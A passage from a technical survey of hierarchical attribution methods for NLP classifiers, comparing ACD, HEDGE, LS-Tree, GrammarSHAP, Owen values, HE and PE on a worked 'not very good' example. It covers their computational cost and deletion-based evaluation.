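Taking the absolute value removes the complete failure, but it lowered the F1 score of merging from 46% to about 30% on the functions with ANDs at the first level. This is probably because absolute values treat cooperation and redundancy alike, so a pair that merely overlaps can take the place of a pair that belongs together. Zhang and colleagues' own method also ignores the sign but lost almost nothing on these functions. It divides each interaction by a total that includes the other effects of the same words, so ignoring the sign seems to work only with a correction like this.

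UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, the code released with the method, comes with instructions for running it on LSTM, convolutional and BERT classifiers of film reviews. The program saves the first and last word of every span in order of importance, and can draw the hierarchy for a chosen sentence. The instructions don't specify how it treats the sign of an interaction, and two implementations of HEDGE could easily differ in whether they take the absolute value. Anyone who relies on the program's trees should therefore check the function that selects the cut. A quick test is to run it on a model that computes a simple OR and see whether it separates the two inputs first.

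### How long a tree takes

ACD's running time depends mainly on computing cluster scores. Each group that enters the tree produces at most two extensions to score. A binary tree over a 52-word sentence contains 103 groups. If about that many enter ACD's tree, the method needs at most 52 + 206 = 258 scores. If it stores the scores it has already computed, it never needs more than 1,378, the number of spans in the sentence.

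With contextual decomposition, each score takes about as long as one run of the network, so computing 258 scores is quick for a small classifier. Sampling and Occlusion averages a cluster's effect over sampled neighbouring words, and using 20 samples per cluster would raise the total to 10,320 runs. Most of those runs would score candidates that never appear in the tree.

HEDGE requires more computation. For a text of n words, it evaluates n − 1 possible first cuts, n − 2 possible second cuts, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2. For 52 words, the total is 1,326 cuts. Each evaluation needs up to four contexts and four masked texts per context, so the model may have to run up to 21,216 times, or 203,520 times for a 160-word review. A program can reuse many results, because a cut in one part of the text doesn't affect interactions in distant spans. The fewest results can be reused when HEDGE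 keeps trimming single words from the end of a long span, since each trim changes the interactions at every remaining cut.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, measured how long several methods took on average to build a tree for one Yelp review on BERT.

| Method | Seconds per review |
| --- | --- |
| HEDGE | 70.3 |
| Ju and colleagues, with LIME scores | 20.4 |
| Ju and colleagues, with leave-one-out scores | 16.2 |
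| PE | 2.2 |

HEDGE was the slowest, although it is the only one of the four restricted to neighbouring words. The restriction limits the number of possible clusters, but HEDGE runs the model repeatedly to evaluate its cuts, which adds more time than the restriction saves. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, the time to build the hierarchy grows with n³ for HEDGE and for both versions of Ju and colleagues' method, where n is the length of the text, so doubling the length multiplies the time by eight. For PE, the time grows with n² log n, so doubling the length multiplies it by a little more than four. These figures come from the developers of the fastest method, but small differences in programming are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 times.

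Existing methods can take more than a minute to explain a prediction that BERT makes in a fraction of a second. In *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that users may give up on explanations that take so long. They say these methods are slow because they go through all the word interactions at every level.

Their method, HETSG, replaces this search with two steps. It finds an important position in the text, then determines the direction of the interaction from there. If the direction is either left or right, HETSG compares only two options for each important position instead of every pair of neighbours in the text. Nie and colleagues tested HETSG on three models and six data sets and found it faster than all the methods they compared it with, with explanations of competitive quality. They judged quality partly with a new metric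 they devised, so the evidence for the gain in speed is stronger. If HETSG chooses positions by the strength of single words, it could miss a phrase such as "used to be", whose words matter little unless they appear together.

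## Taking the clusters from grammar or meaning

ACD and HEDGE use most of their computing time selecting clusters. A constituency parser can instead supply a tree of clusters before anyone runs the model. It divides a sentence into grammatical phrases, and each phrase into smaller ones, down to single words. Readers already recognise these units, which are called constituents. Any method of scoring clusters works on such a tree, and Jin and colleagues also displayed SOC scores on parse trees.

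### Least squares on a parse tree

Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, run the model once on each node of the parse tree, with all other words masked. They then look for the word scores ψ that best reproduce the results:

minimise Σ_S [v(S) − Σ ψᵢ]²

The outer sum runs over the nodes S, and the inner sum over the words in S. The value v(S) is the model's output for S minus its output for a blank text.

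Suppose a parser divides "not very good" into "not" and "very good". The tree's five nodes, with their scores from the invented table, are "not" (−1), "very" (0), "good" (2), "very good" (3) and the whole phrase (−2). The best fit to these scores is −2.38 for "not", −0.13 for "very" and 1.88 for "good". LS-Tree scores "good" above its Shapley value of 0.67 because two of the three clusters that contain the word have positive scores, and only one includes "not".

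Chen and Jordan justify the fit through the Banzhaf value, which averages a word's effect over all subsets of the other words, weighting each subset equally. For "not very good", the Banzhaf values are −2.75, 0.25 and 0.75, the same numbers as in the linear fit to all eight rows of the table. According to their theorem, LS-Tree is the only rule that matches the Banzhaf value when every subset is available and keeps its scores unchanged when someone adds a subset whose value equals the sum of its words' scores. LS-Tree would then extrapolate from interpretable phrases to word combinations that people can't interpret.

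This argument has a gap, because a least-squares fit over all subsets gives the Banzhaf values only if it includes a constant term, and the LS-Tree formula has none. Without the constant, the fit to all eight rows gives −2.38, 0.63 and 1.13.

The word scores are additive, so Chen and Jordan measure interaction separately. They adapt Cook's distance, a statistic that measures how much a fitted model changes when one data point is removed. Here each node is a data point. To score a node, they leave out the larger phrases that contain it, then compare the fits with and without the node. A signed version of this score sums the changes in the word scores.

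When the fit includes only single words, "very" scores 0 and "good" scores 2. Adding the node "very good", which scores 3, raises each word's score by 1/3, so the node's interaction is +0.67. Adding the whole phrase then lowers the three word scores by a total of 2.29. The tree therefore shows that "very" strengthens "good" and that the whole phrase produces a larger change in the opposite direction. This takes only six runs of the model, including one on the blank text.

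### Comparing models at the same node

A tree that doesn't depend on the model makes it easy to compare models. Chen and Jordan tested a linear bag-of-words model, a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on words that express contrast. A model that handles "but" properly should have a strong interaction at the node where "but" joins the rest of its phrase. The table shows the interaction at the parent nodes of two contrast words, divided by the average for all nodes in the same model.

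| Model | "but", SST-2 | "not", SST-2 | "but", Yelp | "not", Yelp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional | 1.69 | 1.67 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| LSTM | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 2.17 |
| BERT | 2.15 | 1.71 | 2.45 | 1.38 |

BERT has the strongest result for "but" on SST-2, though the convolutional network catches up on Yelp, which has about 80 times as many training texts. The ratios understate BERT's sensitivity because they divide by the interaction of its average node, which is also larger. Before that division, BERT's interaction for "not" on Yelp is more than twice the LSTM's.

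Chen and Jordan also looked at three Yelp reviews that contain "while". For BERT, the ratio was 2.17 where the word meant "whereas" and below 0.1 where it referred to time. They describe the same pattern in all three neural networks, but the LSTM's ratio was 1.76 for "We had to walk while the snow blew in our faces", where "while" refers to time.

Chen and Jordan also used interaction scores to study overfitting, which happens when a network learns accidental details of its training data. The scores of overfitted networks varied more on test texts than on training texts. They propose stopping training when this difference becomes statistically significant, a check that needs no labels.

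### Constituents as single features

*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) computes Shapley values separately at each level of the parse tree. At each level, it always keeps or removes the words of a constituent together. If the features are "not" and "very good", then "not" scores −3 and "very good" scores 1, the same score it had as a unit in Zhang and colleagues' interaction trees. At the level of single words, the ordinary Shapley values of "very" and "good" add up to 0.83 rather than 1, so the scores are not strictly additive between levels.

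GrammarSHAP extends KernelSHAP, an estimator from Lundberg and Lee that normally replaces missing words with material from other texts. Mosca and colleagues found that these replacements made the method slow and hid evidence against the prediction. Using mask tokens instead made it 60 times faster. On a laptop, GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds to explain one prediction of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Adding up ordinary KernelSHAP word scores took 3,554 seconds, and the partition explainer in the SHAP software library took 2 seconds.

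There is little evidence that GrammarSHAP gives better explanations. Mosca and colleagues judged quality by looking at examples, where GrammarSHAP identified both the praise and the criticism in mixed reviews but summed KernelSHAP word scores did not. But they had already blamed this fault on the replacement texts that KernelSHAP normally uses, so the improvement may come from GrammarSHAP's mask tokens rather than its use of grammar.

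### Sharing credit among groups, then within them

The partition explainer uses the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The Owen value first divides the output among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members. Equivalently, it averages each player's contribution over only the orders that keep the members of each group together. With the groups "not" and "very good", "not" can't come between "very" and "good", so four of the six orders remain.

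| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| good, very, not | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| Average (Owen value) | −3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For a word i in group G, with m groups in all, the formula applies the Shapley weights twice:

Σ_R [|R|!(m − |R| − 1)!/m!] Σ_S [|S|!(|G| − |S| − 1)!/|G|!] · [v(R, S and i) − v(R and S)]

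R runs over sets of other groups, each wholly present or wholly absent, and S runs over sets of other words in G.

Changing the groups changes the scores even though the model stays the same. With the groups "not very" and "good", the Owen value of "good" falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Owen values are additive, so "very good" gets 1 instead of the 3 it scores alone. A tree of Owen values therefore cannot show that "not" reversed strong praise.

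SHAP applies the same calculation recursively through a whole tree. The results for nested groups are sometimes called Winter values (SHAP, *Simple California Demo 2.0*). For a binary tree, *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) writes the recursion as an average, at each split, of the word's effect with the other half present and its effect with the other half absent. A balanced tree of depth d has 2ᵈ words and needs about 4ᵈ runs of the model, which is the square of the number of words. A 64-word text therefore needs about 4,096 runs.

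Parse trees are often very unbalanced. If every split in a 20-word sentence removes just one word, the last two words each have 2¹⁹ contexts, or 524,288. The partition explainer therefore works within a budget. According to Rashid and colleagues, it repeatedly splits the group with the largest total score until the budget runs out. Any group it hasn't split keeps its credit as a unit, which SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes as reasonable for neighbouring words. But praise and criticism in the same group can cancel, leaving a total too small to trigger a split. This may be why Mosca and colleagues found the partition explainer too coarse to show contributions within sentences.

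*SyntaxShap* (2024) explains generated text using a different kind of parse, a dependency tree, which links words to the words they depend on. It permits only certain word combinations, chosen by each word's level in the tree, so its scores don't necessarily add up to the model's output.

### Dividing a reward among phrases

Scores that serve as rewards must add up to the right total. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually gives one score to a complete answer, which provides little information about which words helped. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides that score among tokens, parsed phrases or sentences, using Owen values to reduce the computation. It assigns each phrase's share to the phrase's last token.

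Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives the average reward after training for SCAR and three alternatives.

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Equal shares | Shares from attention weights | SCAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Summarising posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

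A language model acting as judge also rated SCAR's summaries above those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons. Cao and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. On the summarising task, scoring grammatical phrases gave more reward per hour of computing than scoring single tokens.

These results provide little evidence about whether the phrases match how the reward model combines words. An answer's total reward is the same however SCAR divides it, so a poor choice of phrases can slow learning but can't change which behaviour is optimal. Unsuitable phrases therefore do less harm here than in an explanation. SCAR still relies on the reward model to score answers in which some phrases have been replaced with blanks.

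### Consistency between levels

Work on images suggests that some groupings are unsuitable however much computation is available. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, require that a model that recognises a category in a small region also recognise it in the larger region containing that one in the tree. Rectangular grids can break this rule. For example, a model might recognise a dog from its face alone, but not from a larger rectangle where background clutter obscures it.

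Their method instead merges neighbouring regions that have similar scores. On a set of photographs, its explanations overlapped better with the outlines of the objects than ordinary SHAP's did (0.34 against 0.28), but SHAP did better on a test that used boxes around the objects (0.61 against 0.47). The choice of groups clearly matters, but this rule doesn't always improve explanations on every measure.

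The rule is also a poor fit for language. "Good" scores 2 and "not very good" scores −2, so any tree that shows these scores faithfully breaks the rule. To prove that their method satisfies the rule, Zhou and colleagues assume that a merged region scores roughly the average of its parts, which excludes the reversals that hierarchical attribution is supposed to find.

### When the model groups words differently

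A second classifier could give "not good" a score of 1 instead of −2 and match the first on every other row of the table. It would add the scores of "not" and "good" when they appear together, and reverse the praise only when "very" is also present. LS-Tree would give both classifiers identical word scores and interactions, because "not good" is not a node in the tree. GrammarSHAP's word scores would change, but its scores for "not" and "very good" would stay the same.

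A parse tree is therefore useful for seeing how the model scores the units a grammarian would choose, but only those units. It can show that a model mishandles a clause, but not that the model relies on a combination of words that crosses the clause's boundary. This limitation may often matter. When Zhang and colleagues built trees from BERT's own interactions on SST-2, the trees matched a parser's barely better than random trees did. Their trees have errors too, so the low agreement doesn't prove that BERT ignores grammar, but it gives little reason to assume that BERT groups words as the parser does.

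Fixed trees seem most useful for comparing models or checking a known construction such as negation. Letting the model's outputs influence the groups is better for finding unexpected behaviour. PE, the fast method from Chen, Li and colleagues, falls between these approaches because syntax is only one influence on its tree.

### Grouping related words across texts

Words can also be grouped by meaning, even if they appear in different texts. In *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers*, Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) trained a convolutional network to detect complaints in Yelp reviews of restaurants, hotels and beauty businesses. They scored each word in each review, combined the scores across reviews, and grouped the most important words by sentiment, part of speech or similarity to chosen words. Adjectives made up 397 of the 800 entries in their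 lists of top words.

To look for gender bias, the researchers compared each word's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) with the embeddings of words such as "he" and "she". The network trained on all three kinds of business relied on few strongly gendered words. When they trained a separate network for each kind, the women's names "Tina" and "Natalie" appeared among the important words. A tree for a single review would probably not reveal this pattern, because each name might look like an accident.

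However, Jalali and colleagues group the words only after scoring them, so the groups do not show interactions. The results also depend on the embeddings, which associate "architect" with men and "nurse" with women. A group selected this way can suggest a bias, but someone would still have to change the names in the reviews to see whether the predictions change.

### A hierarchy inside the classifier

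*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) avoids the mismatch between the tree and the model by building a classifier, HINT, around a hierarchy. HINT first combines the words of each sentence into two representations, one for evidence about the label and one for the sentence's topic, which it learns without using the labels. It then links sentences with similar topics, lets them influence one another, and averages the results to classify the document.

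The explanation follows the same steps, highlighting important words, giving each sentence a topic and a predicted label, and grouping the sentences by topic. In a mixed film review, a reader can see that the comments on the acting and script were negative, while those on the soundtrack were positive.

This structure did not reduce accuracy. HINT reached 89.1% on IMDB film reviews and 95.4% on Guardian news articles, against 87.6% and 94.3% for BERT. Three raters also scored its explanations of 100 documents higher than those of two other interpretable classifiers. They gave HINT an average of 4.28 out of 5 for how well its explanations reflected its predictions, against 4.06 for the next best classifier. The raters agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.37 where 1 is perfect agreement, and raters can't see whether an explanation matches a network's internal computation.

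A built-in hierarchy doesn't make every part of the explanation faithful. When Yan and colleagues masked the words that HINT's attention weighted most, the attention weights predicted the loss of accuracy less well than a competing classifier's word masks did. Masking the top words of HINT's topics worked better. Removing 60 lowered accuracy by 4.6%, compared with 2.3% for the competitor's top 60. HINT does use sentence boundaries in its computation, but an LSTM still combines the words inside each sentence, so a phrase such as "not very good" is as hard to explain as before. HINT also has to be trained from scratch, so it can't explain a classifier already in use.

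## Clusters of words that are not next to each other

A hierarchy of spans can't join "not" to "good" in "not very good" without including "very". Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, note this limitation in the methods that grew out of contextual decomposition. In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the restriction to adjacent words the "connecting rule" and argue, as they had in their 2022 preprint, for dropping it.

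### When the important words are far apart

One of their examples is a positive review, "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring". The important combination is "courage" with "is inspiring", but six words separate them. The shortest span that contains both covers nine of the eleven words, including "repression", which a sentiment classifier may well count as negative. It is therefore hard to tell from that span's score how the model combined "courage" with "inspiring".

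The problem is worse when the input consists of two texts. In MNLI, a set of text pairs, the model must decide whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In an example about a buffet, Ju and colleagues found that the prediction of entailment depended on "available" in one text and "has a" in the other. In a tree of spans, every cluster that links the two texts must include the boundary between them. Any two such clusters overlap, so one must contain the other. The tree therefore can't put "has a" and "available" in one cluster and another linked pair, such as the word "buffet" in each text, in a separate cluster.

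Ju and colleagues also argue that because self-attention relates all the words of a text in parallel, nothing in a transformer's architecture makes it combine neighbours first. This argument is weaker, because it shows only that a transformer can combine distant words in one step, not that a trained one does. Zhang and colleagues measured how often merging only neighbours passes over a stronger distant pair. This happened more often on an LSTM, which reads one word at a time, than on BERT, a transformer, which is the opposite of what the argument would suggest.

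### Merging the strongest pair

Ju and colleagues' method, HE (for hierarchical explanations), turns an ordinary attribution method into a hierarchical one:

1. Choose an attribution method, such as leave-one-out or LIME, and treat every word as a cluster.
2. For each pair of clusters, mask one and record how much the other's score changes. Then swap the two, and add the absolute values of both changes.
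3. Merge the pair with the highest total, wherever its words stand in the text.
4. Score the new cluster and compare it with each of the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one cluster contains the whole text.

If A(a) is the score of cluster a in the full text and A₋b(a) is its score when b is masked, the interaction is

φ(a, b) = |A(a) − A₋b(a)| + |A(b) − A₋a(b)|

Leave-one-out and LIME can produce different trees for the same prediction. Ju and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the scores mean different things under different methods.

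With leave-one-out, A(a) is the output for the full text minus the output without a. The change in that score when b is masked is then

v(all) − v(without a) − v(without b) + v(without a and b)

This is again the second difference, with every other word present. Swapping a and b doesn't change it, so HE's interaction is twice its absolute value. Ju and colleagues point out in the preprint that HEDGE's measure has the same four terms but keeps the sign.

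Using the invented scores for "not very good", the calculation is as follows.

| Pair | First word's score, before and after masking the second | Second word's score, before and after masking the first | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not, good | −5, −1 | −1, 3 | 8 |
| not, very | −5, −4 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| very, good | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | 0 |

HE therefore joins "not" and "good" first. ACD joined "very good" when it worked with the positive scores, and HEDGE kept "not very" together, so neither could show the strongest interaction in the phrase. HE's tree also doesn't depend on which of the two labels the scores refer to, because switching labels reverses every sign but leaves the absolute values unchanged.

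HE misses that "very" strengthens "good". It measures each pair with the rest of the text in place, and when "not" is present, adding "very" to "good" makes no difference. The same limitation affects redundant evidence. HE detects the overlap between "superb" and "moving" because masking both has an effect that masking only one does not. But if the review also calls the film "brilliant", and any one of the three words is enough for the prediction, masking two of them changes nothing, so all three pairwise interactions are 0.

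There is another difficulty with leave-one-out, which is that HE uses it to score the clusters as well as to choose them.

| Cluster | Leave-one-out score | Score on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not | −5 | −1 |
| very | 0 | 0 |
| good | −1 | 2 |
| not, good | −2 | −2 |
| not very good | −2 | −2 |

The tree contains the right pair, but no score in the leave-one-out column is positive, so a reader can't see that "good" was praise before "not" reversed it. The standalone scores show the reversal clearly. The merging procedure would also work if clusters were chosen with one kind of score and displayed with another, though HE doesn't do this.

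### Using LIME instead

To find a word's LIME score with another cluster masked, HE selects the existing masked copies of the text that lack that cluster, about half of them, and fits the linear model again using only those. Ju and colleagues reuse copies instead of drawing new ones because LIME's scores vary from one set of copies to the next, and HE could count that variation as an interaction.

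We can imitate this with the equal-weight linear fit to all eight rows of the invented table, which gave −2.75 for "not" and 0.75 for "good". The same fit gives −1 for "not" when we use only the four rows without "good", and 2.5 for "good" when we use only the four rows without "not". Each score changes by 1.75, so the interaction is 3.5. The other two pairs each have an interaction of 0.5.

"Not" and "good" again merge first, but the interaction between "very" and "good" is no longer 0. LIME's samples include texts with and without the third word, so each of the three results equals the absolute value of the average interaction between a pair of words. LIME can therefore detect some interactions that leave-one-out misses, such as the overlap among three redundant words.

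However, the scores at different levels of the tree come from separate linear fits, so they can't be compared, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious drawback, because the point of a hierarchy is to compare its levels.

### Comparing free, adjacent and random merging

Ju and colleagues tested the restriction directly by keeping the leave-one-out scores and changing only the merging rule. One variant merged the adjacent pair with the strongest interaction, and another merged clusters at random. They ran all the versions on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and for 1,000 text pairs from MNLI, then masked the words in the highest-scoring clusters and measured how much the model's performance fell.

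Free merging beat adjacent merging on both data sets at every percentage of words masked. Adjacent merging beat both random merging and ordinary leave-one-out. Random merging was slightly better than leave-one-out on SST-2 but barely helped on MNLI. Ju and colleagues suggest this is because SST-2 sentences are so short that even a random cluster has a fair chance of containing a meaningful combination of words.

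The comparison is well designed because the two main variants differ only in whether they restrict the search to neighbours. But the test resembles the method. Leave-one-out gives a cluster a high score if masking it lowers the prediction, and the test masks high-scoring clusters and measures how far the prediction falls. A search over all pairs has more opportunities to find such clusters than a search over neighbours. The result is good evidence that influential combinations of words are often not contiguous, but weaker evidence that the tree shows how the model combined the words.

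Ju and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind tend to favour methods that erase words, such as leave-one-out. They did not ask people to judge the trees, because they thought a reliable study would have to be very large. Instead, they published drawings of all 3,742 explanations.

Later deletion tests by Chen, Li and colleagues don't settle whether clusters should be limited to adjacent words. HEDGE, which has this limit, mostly did better than HE with leave-one-out scores on the standard BERT model, but HE did better on a larger BERT and on a small version of T5, another transformer. HEDGE and HE also score clusters differently, so these results are weaker evidence about adjacency than the original comparison.

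### How much do distant words interact?

Restricting clusters to adjacent words would do little harm if distant words rarely affected each other. Jin and colleagues hypothesise that distant words usually don't, which fits their finding that widening the window of sampled neighbours eventually brings little improvement.

That evidence is indirect. The experiment's reference points, linear-classifier weights and human ratings, don't depend on distant words. An average over many phrases can level off even if a few of them interact strongly with distant words. And the experiment used film reviews, while the strongest examples against the restriction come from comparing two texts.

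In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (also titled *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*), Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions directly by masking pairs of tokens while BERT or GPT-2 predicted a word. In both models, the average interaction fell steadily as the two tokens moved apart, and it also fell as they moved away from the word being predicted.

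Even among pairs of words the same distance apart, those with a closer grammatical connection tended to interact more. This was clearer in BERT than in GPT-2, particularly when the words were far apart. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020) reports that proximity was a dominant factor in how interdependent words were in an LSTM that predicts words, but that at any given distance, words with a closer grammatical connection were more interdependent.

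These results make adjacency a reasonable first guess about which words to group, but it won't always be right. The results also come from models predicting a word, a task in which nearby words carry much of the information. A model that judges whether one text entails another has to compare a word in one text with its counterpart in the other, however far apart they are.

Searches that allow any combination of words do find clusters whose words are far apart. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model had to judge whether "You should not pull the lever" was true, and it wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. Their method found that two occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. These words are spread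 over at least three sentences. The combination is typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering that version. A tree of spans could have combined these words only by including most of the text between them.

HE can reach a group of non-adjacent words only by first joining some of its members. Butler and colleagues found that strong interactions usually contain smaller strong ones, which is encouraging for HE. Their finding did not depend on the words being adjacent.

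However, allowing clusters of non-adjacent words makes the search more likely to pick spurious pairs. A 20-word sentence has 19 adjacent pairs but 190 pairs in all. If masking occasionally produces a large change for reasons unrelated to meaning, a search over all pairs has ten times as many chances to pick such a pair, so the quality of the interaction measure matters more.

Jumelet and Zuidema show one way to check it. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages whose rules determine which symbols depend on each other. A faithful measure should assign high interactions to symbols that depend on each other, whether or not they are adjacent. Results varied widely across the methods they tested, and success on the artificial languages did not necessarily carry over to a language model evaluating real sentences. Running HE on such networks with and without the restriction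 would avoid the circularity of the deletion test.

### Computing and drawing the tree

HE with leave-one-out compares every pair of words at the start, then compares each new cluster with all the others. This takes (n − 1)² comparisons for n words, so a 52-word sentence needs 2,601, against at most 150 if only neighbours can merge. Each comparison takes about three runs of the model, or 7,803 in total, but storing earlier outputs saves at least half of them. The interaction between two clusters does not need to be recomputed when others merge, because all the remaining words stay in the text either way.

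The LIME version also has to refit the linear model for each cluster at every level. Ju and colleagues limited it to ten levels to save time. A complete tree for a 52-word sentence needs 51 mergers, so ten levels leave out most of the hierarchy.

The result is also harder to read, because the branches of a tree drawn above the sentence will cross if clusters can skip words. Ju and colleagues instead draw a row for each merger. The bottom row shows the scores of the single words. Each row above it shows only the new cluster and its score, with the cluster's words in their original positions, so a reader has to remember the other clusters at that level.

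Some of these hierarchies have little structure. In "A beguiling splash of pastel colors and prankish comedy from Disney", HE first joined "beguiling" and "comedy". It then added "splash", "prankish" and the remaining words one at a time, so all ten mergers built a single cluster. The drawing shows how the score changed with each merger, but the grouping is little more than a ranking of the words. This is probably because a large cluster has more words that can interact with the next word, and HE doesn't correct for cluster size. The ratio that Zhang and colleagues use for their interaction trees should reduce this problem.

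Other HE trees do branch. For another review, HE joined "intense" with "certainly", built "shouldn't hurt" separately, and then combined the two. For a contradictory pair of texts in MNLI, it first built "don't know" and "know exactly", then joined them into a cluster that supported the prediction of contradiction. A tree of spans could not have joined these two phrases without including the words between them.

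### PE: a faster tree with help from grammar

Chen, Li and colleagues also allow clusters of distant words, but they want a faster method that takes account of meaning and grammar. PE (Poincaré Explanation) represents each word as a point in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre. Trees fit well into such a space because their number of branches also grows with depth. PE uses the Poincaré ball, which represents the whole space inside a ball of radius 1. A point at radius r is 2 tanh⁻¹(r) from the centre, which is 1.1 for r = 0.5, 2.9 for r = 0.9 and 5.3 for r = 0.99.

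Chen, Li and colleagues place the words there using two probes, which are matrices that extract information from the model's internal representations. The meaning probe learns a central point for each label and places texts near the point for their correct label. The grammar probe learns from sentences with known dependency trees. It places words so that their squared distance from the centre matches their depth in the tree, and the squared distance between two words matches the number of links between them.

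PE then gives each pair of words a and b a weight:

e(a, b) = −φ(a, b) + α₁ · d_meaning(a, b) + ½α₂ · [depth(a) + depth(b)]

Here φ(a, b) is the pair's contribution to the prediction, d_meaning is their distance under the meaning probe, and depth is a word's distance from the centre under the grammar probe. The settings α₁ and α₂ control how much the probes matter. PE puts the pairs in a queue, repeatedly merges the pair with the lowest weight, and adds the new cluster to the queue. This resembles the standard way to build a minimum spanning tree, which connects a set of points using links with the lowest total weight. Unlike that method, PE has to calculate new weights as clusters form.

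The grammar term favours words near the top of the dependency tree, whether or not they belong together grammatically. In "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", using this term replaced one "the" with "center" in the cluster "the", "temperature", "the" and "earth". The new cluster is easier to interpret, but a probe shows only that the model's representations contain grammatical information, not that the classifier uses it.

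### The "Shapley" score in PE

Chen, Li and colleagues describe the contribution φ as an estimate of the Shapley value, but their formula for a word is

φ(a) = f(all words) − f(all words except a)

where f is the probability of the predicted label. This is leave-one-out, which uses only the largest of the sets that a Shapley value averages over.

They justify the shortcut by noting that self-attention itself ignores word order and that a pretrained language model can fill in blanks from context. They therefore assume that the contributions of larger sets already include those of smaller ones.

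Neither fact supports that assumption. The "orders" in a Shapley value are the orders in which words are added to the input, not their order in the sentence, so insensitivity to word order doesn't make the smaller sets unnecessary. The ability to fill in blanks could make the output change less when a word is missing, but the size of that change can still depend on the context. If a word's effect were the same in every context, leave-one-out would equal the Shapley value, but there would be no interactions for a tree to show.

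Another problem is that the pair score measures the effect of removing both words, not their interaction, so PE can join two words simply because one of them has a large effect. For the negative label, removing "not" and "very" lowers the score from 2 to −2, since only "good" remains. Removing "not" and "good" lowers it only to 0. If the probes have no weight, PE therefore joins "not" and "very" first, although HE gives that pair an interaction of only 2, compared with 8 for "not" and "good".

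Chen, Li and colleagues also offer a proof that their procedure, PE, finds the best possible tree, meaning the one with the lowest cost. To calculate a tree's cost, they multiply each pair's weight by the number of words in the smallest cluster that contains both words, and add the results. Suppose the three pairs among three words have weights of 1, 2 and 3. Joining the pair with weight 1 first gives a cost of 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 17, while joining the pair with weight 3 first gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 15. PE joins the pair with the lowest weight first, so it chooses the tree with the highest cost. Chen, Li and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their three-word formula counts the two later pairs once each instead of three times. PE may still build useful trees, but this proof doesn't show that they are optimal.

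### What the speed comes from

PE was the fastest method on the standard BERT model, taking 2.2 seconds per Yelp review while the others took 16 to 70. It was also the fastest on two other models. The table shows the average number of seconds each method took to build a tree.

| Model | PE | HE, leave-one-out | HE, LIME | HEDGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Large | 9.9 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 120.3 |
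| flan-t5-small | 1.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 37.8 |

These times are per input and don't include training the two probes. Chen, Li and colleagues name the need for training as a limitation because it makes PE harder to apply to new models. PE is fast because it avoids repeated sampling and uses a queue, so it doesn't have to search all the pairs again after each merger. The hyperbolic space doesn't explain the speed. HE with leave-one-out could use the same kind of queue, because its existing interactions don't change when other clusters merge.

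There is less evidence that PE's trees are better. Chen, Li and colleagues compare PE's tree with HE's for a positive review that mentions "lovingly dished out humor". PE first joined "out" and "humor", then added "delightful" from earlier in the sentence, while HE joined "delightful" with "in" and then with "stereotypes". The researchers prefer PE's tree because its early clusters are more closely related to the label. That makes it more plausible to a reader, but the classifier could have actually combined "delightful" with "stereotypes". PE's deletion tests don't resolve this, because they rank single words by a separate formula and don't use the tree.

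## Testing the scores by deleting words

Researchers can't read the correct score for a phrase off a trained network, so they usually check scores indirectly. If the high-scoring words are the ones a prediction depends on, deleting them should change the prediction. Most published comparisons of hierarchical methods use some version of this test.

### AOPC, log-odds and cohesion

The usual measure is AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. Chen and colleagues compute it for HEDGE by deleting the top-scored k% of the words in each test text:

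AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σ [p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without its top k%)]

The sum runs over N texts x, and ŷ is the label that the model predicts for the full text. A higher AOPC is better. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the longer version that gives the measure its name, deleting words one at a time until none remain and averaging the fall over all the steps.

In the invented table for "not very good", the whole phrase scores −2, which gives the negative label a probability of 0.88. Deleting words changes that probability as follows.

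| Words deleted | Words left | Probability of "negative" | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not | very good | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| very | not good | 0.88 | 0 |
| good | not very | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| not, very | good | 0.12 | 0.76 |
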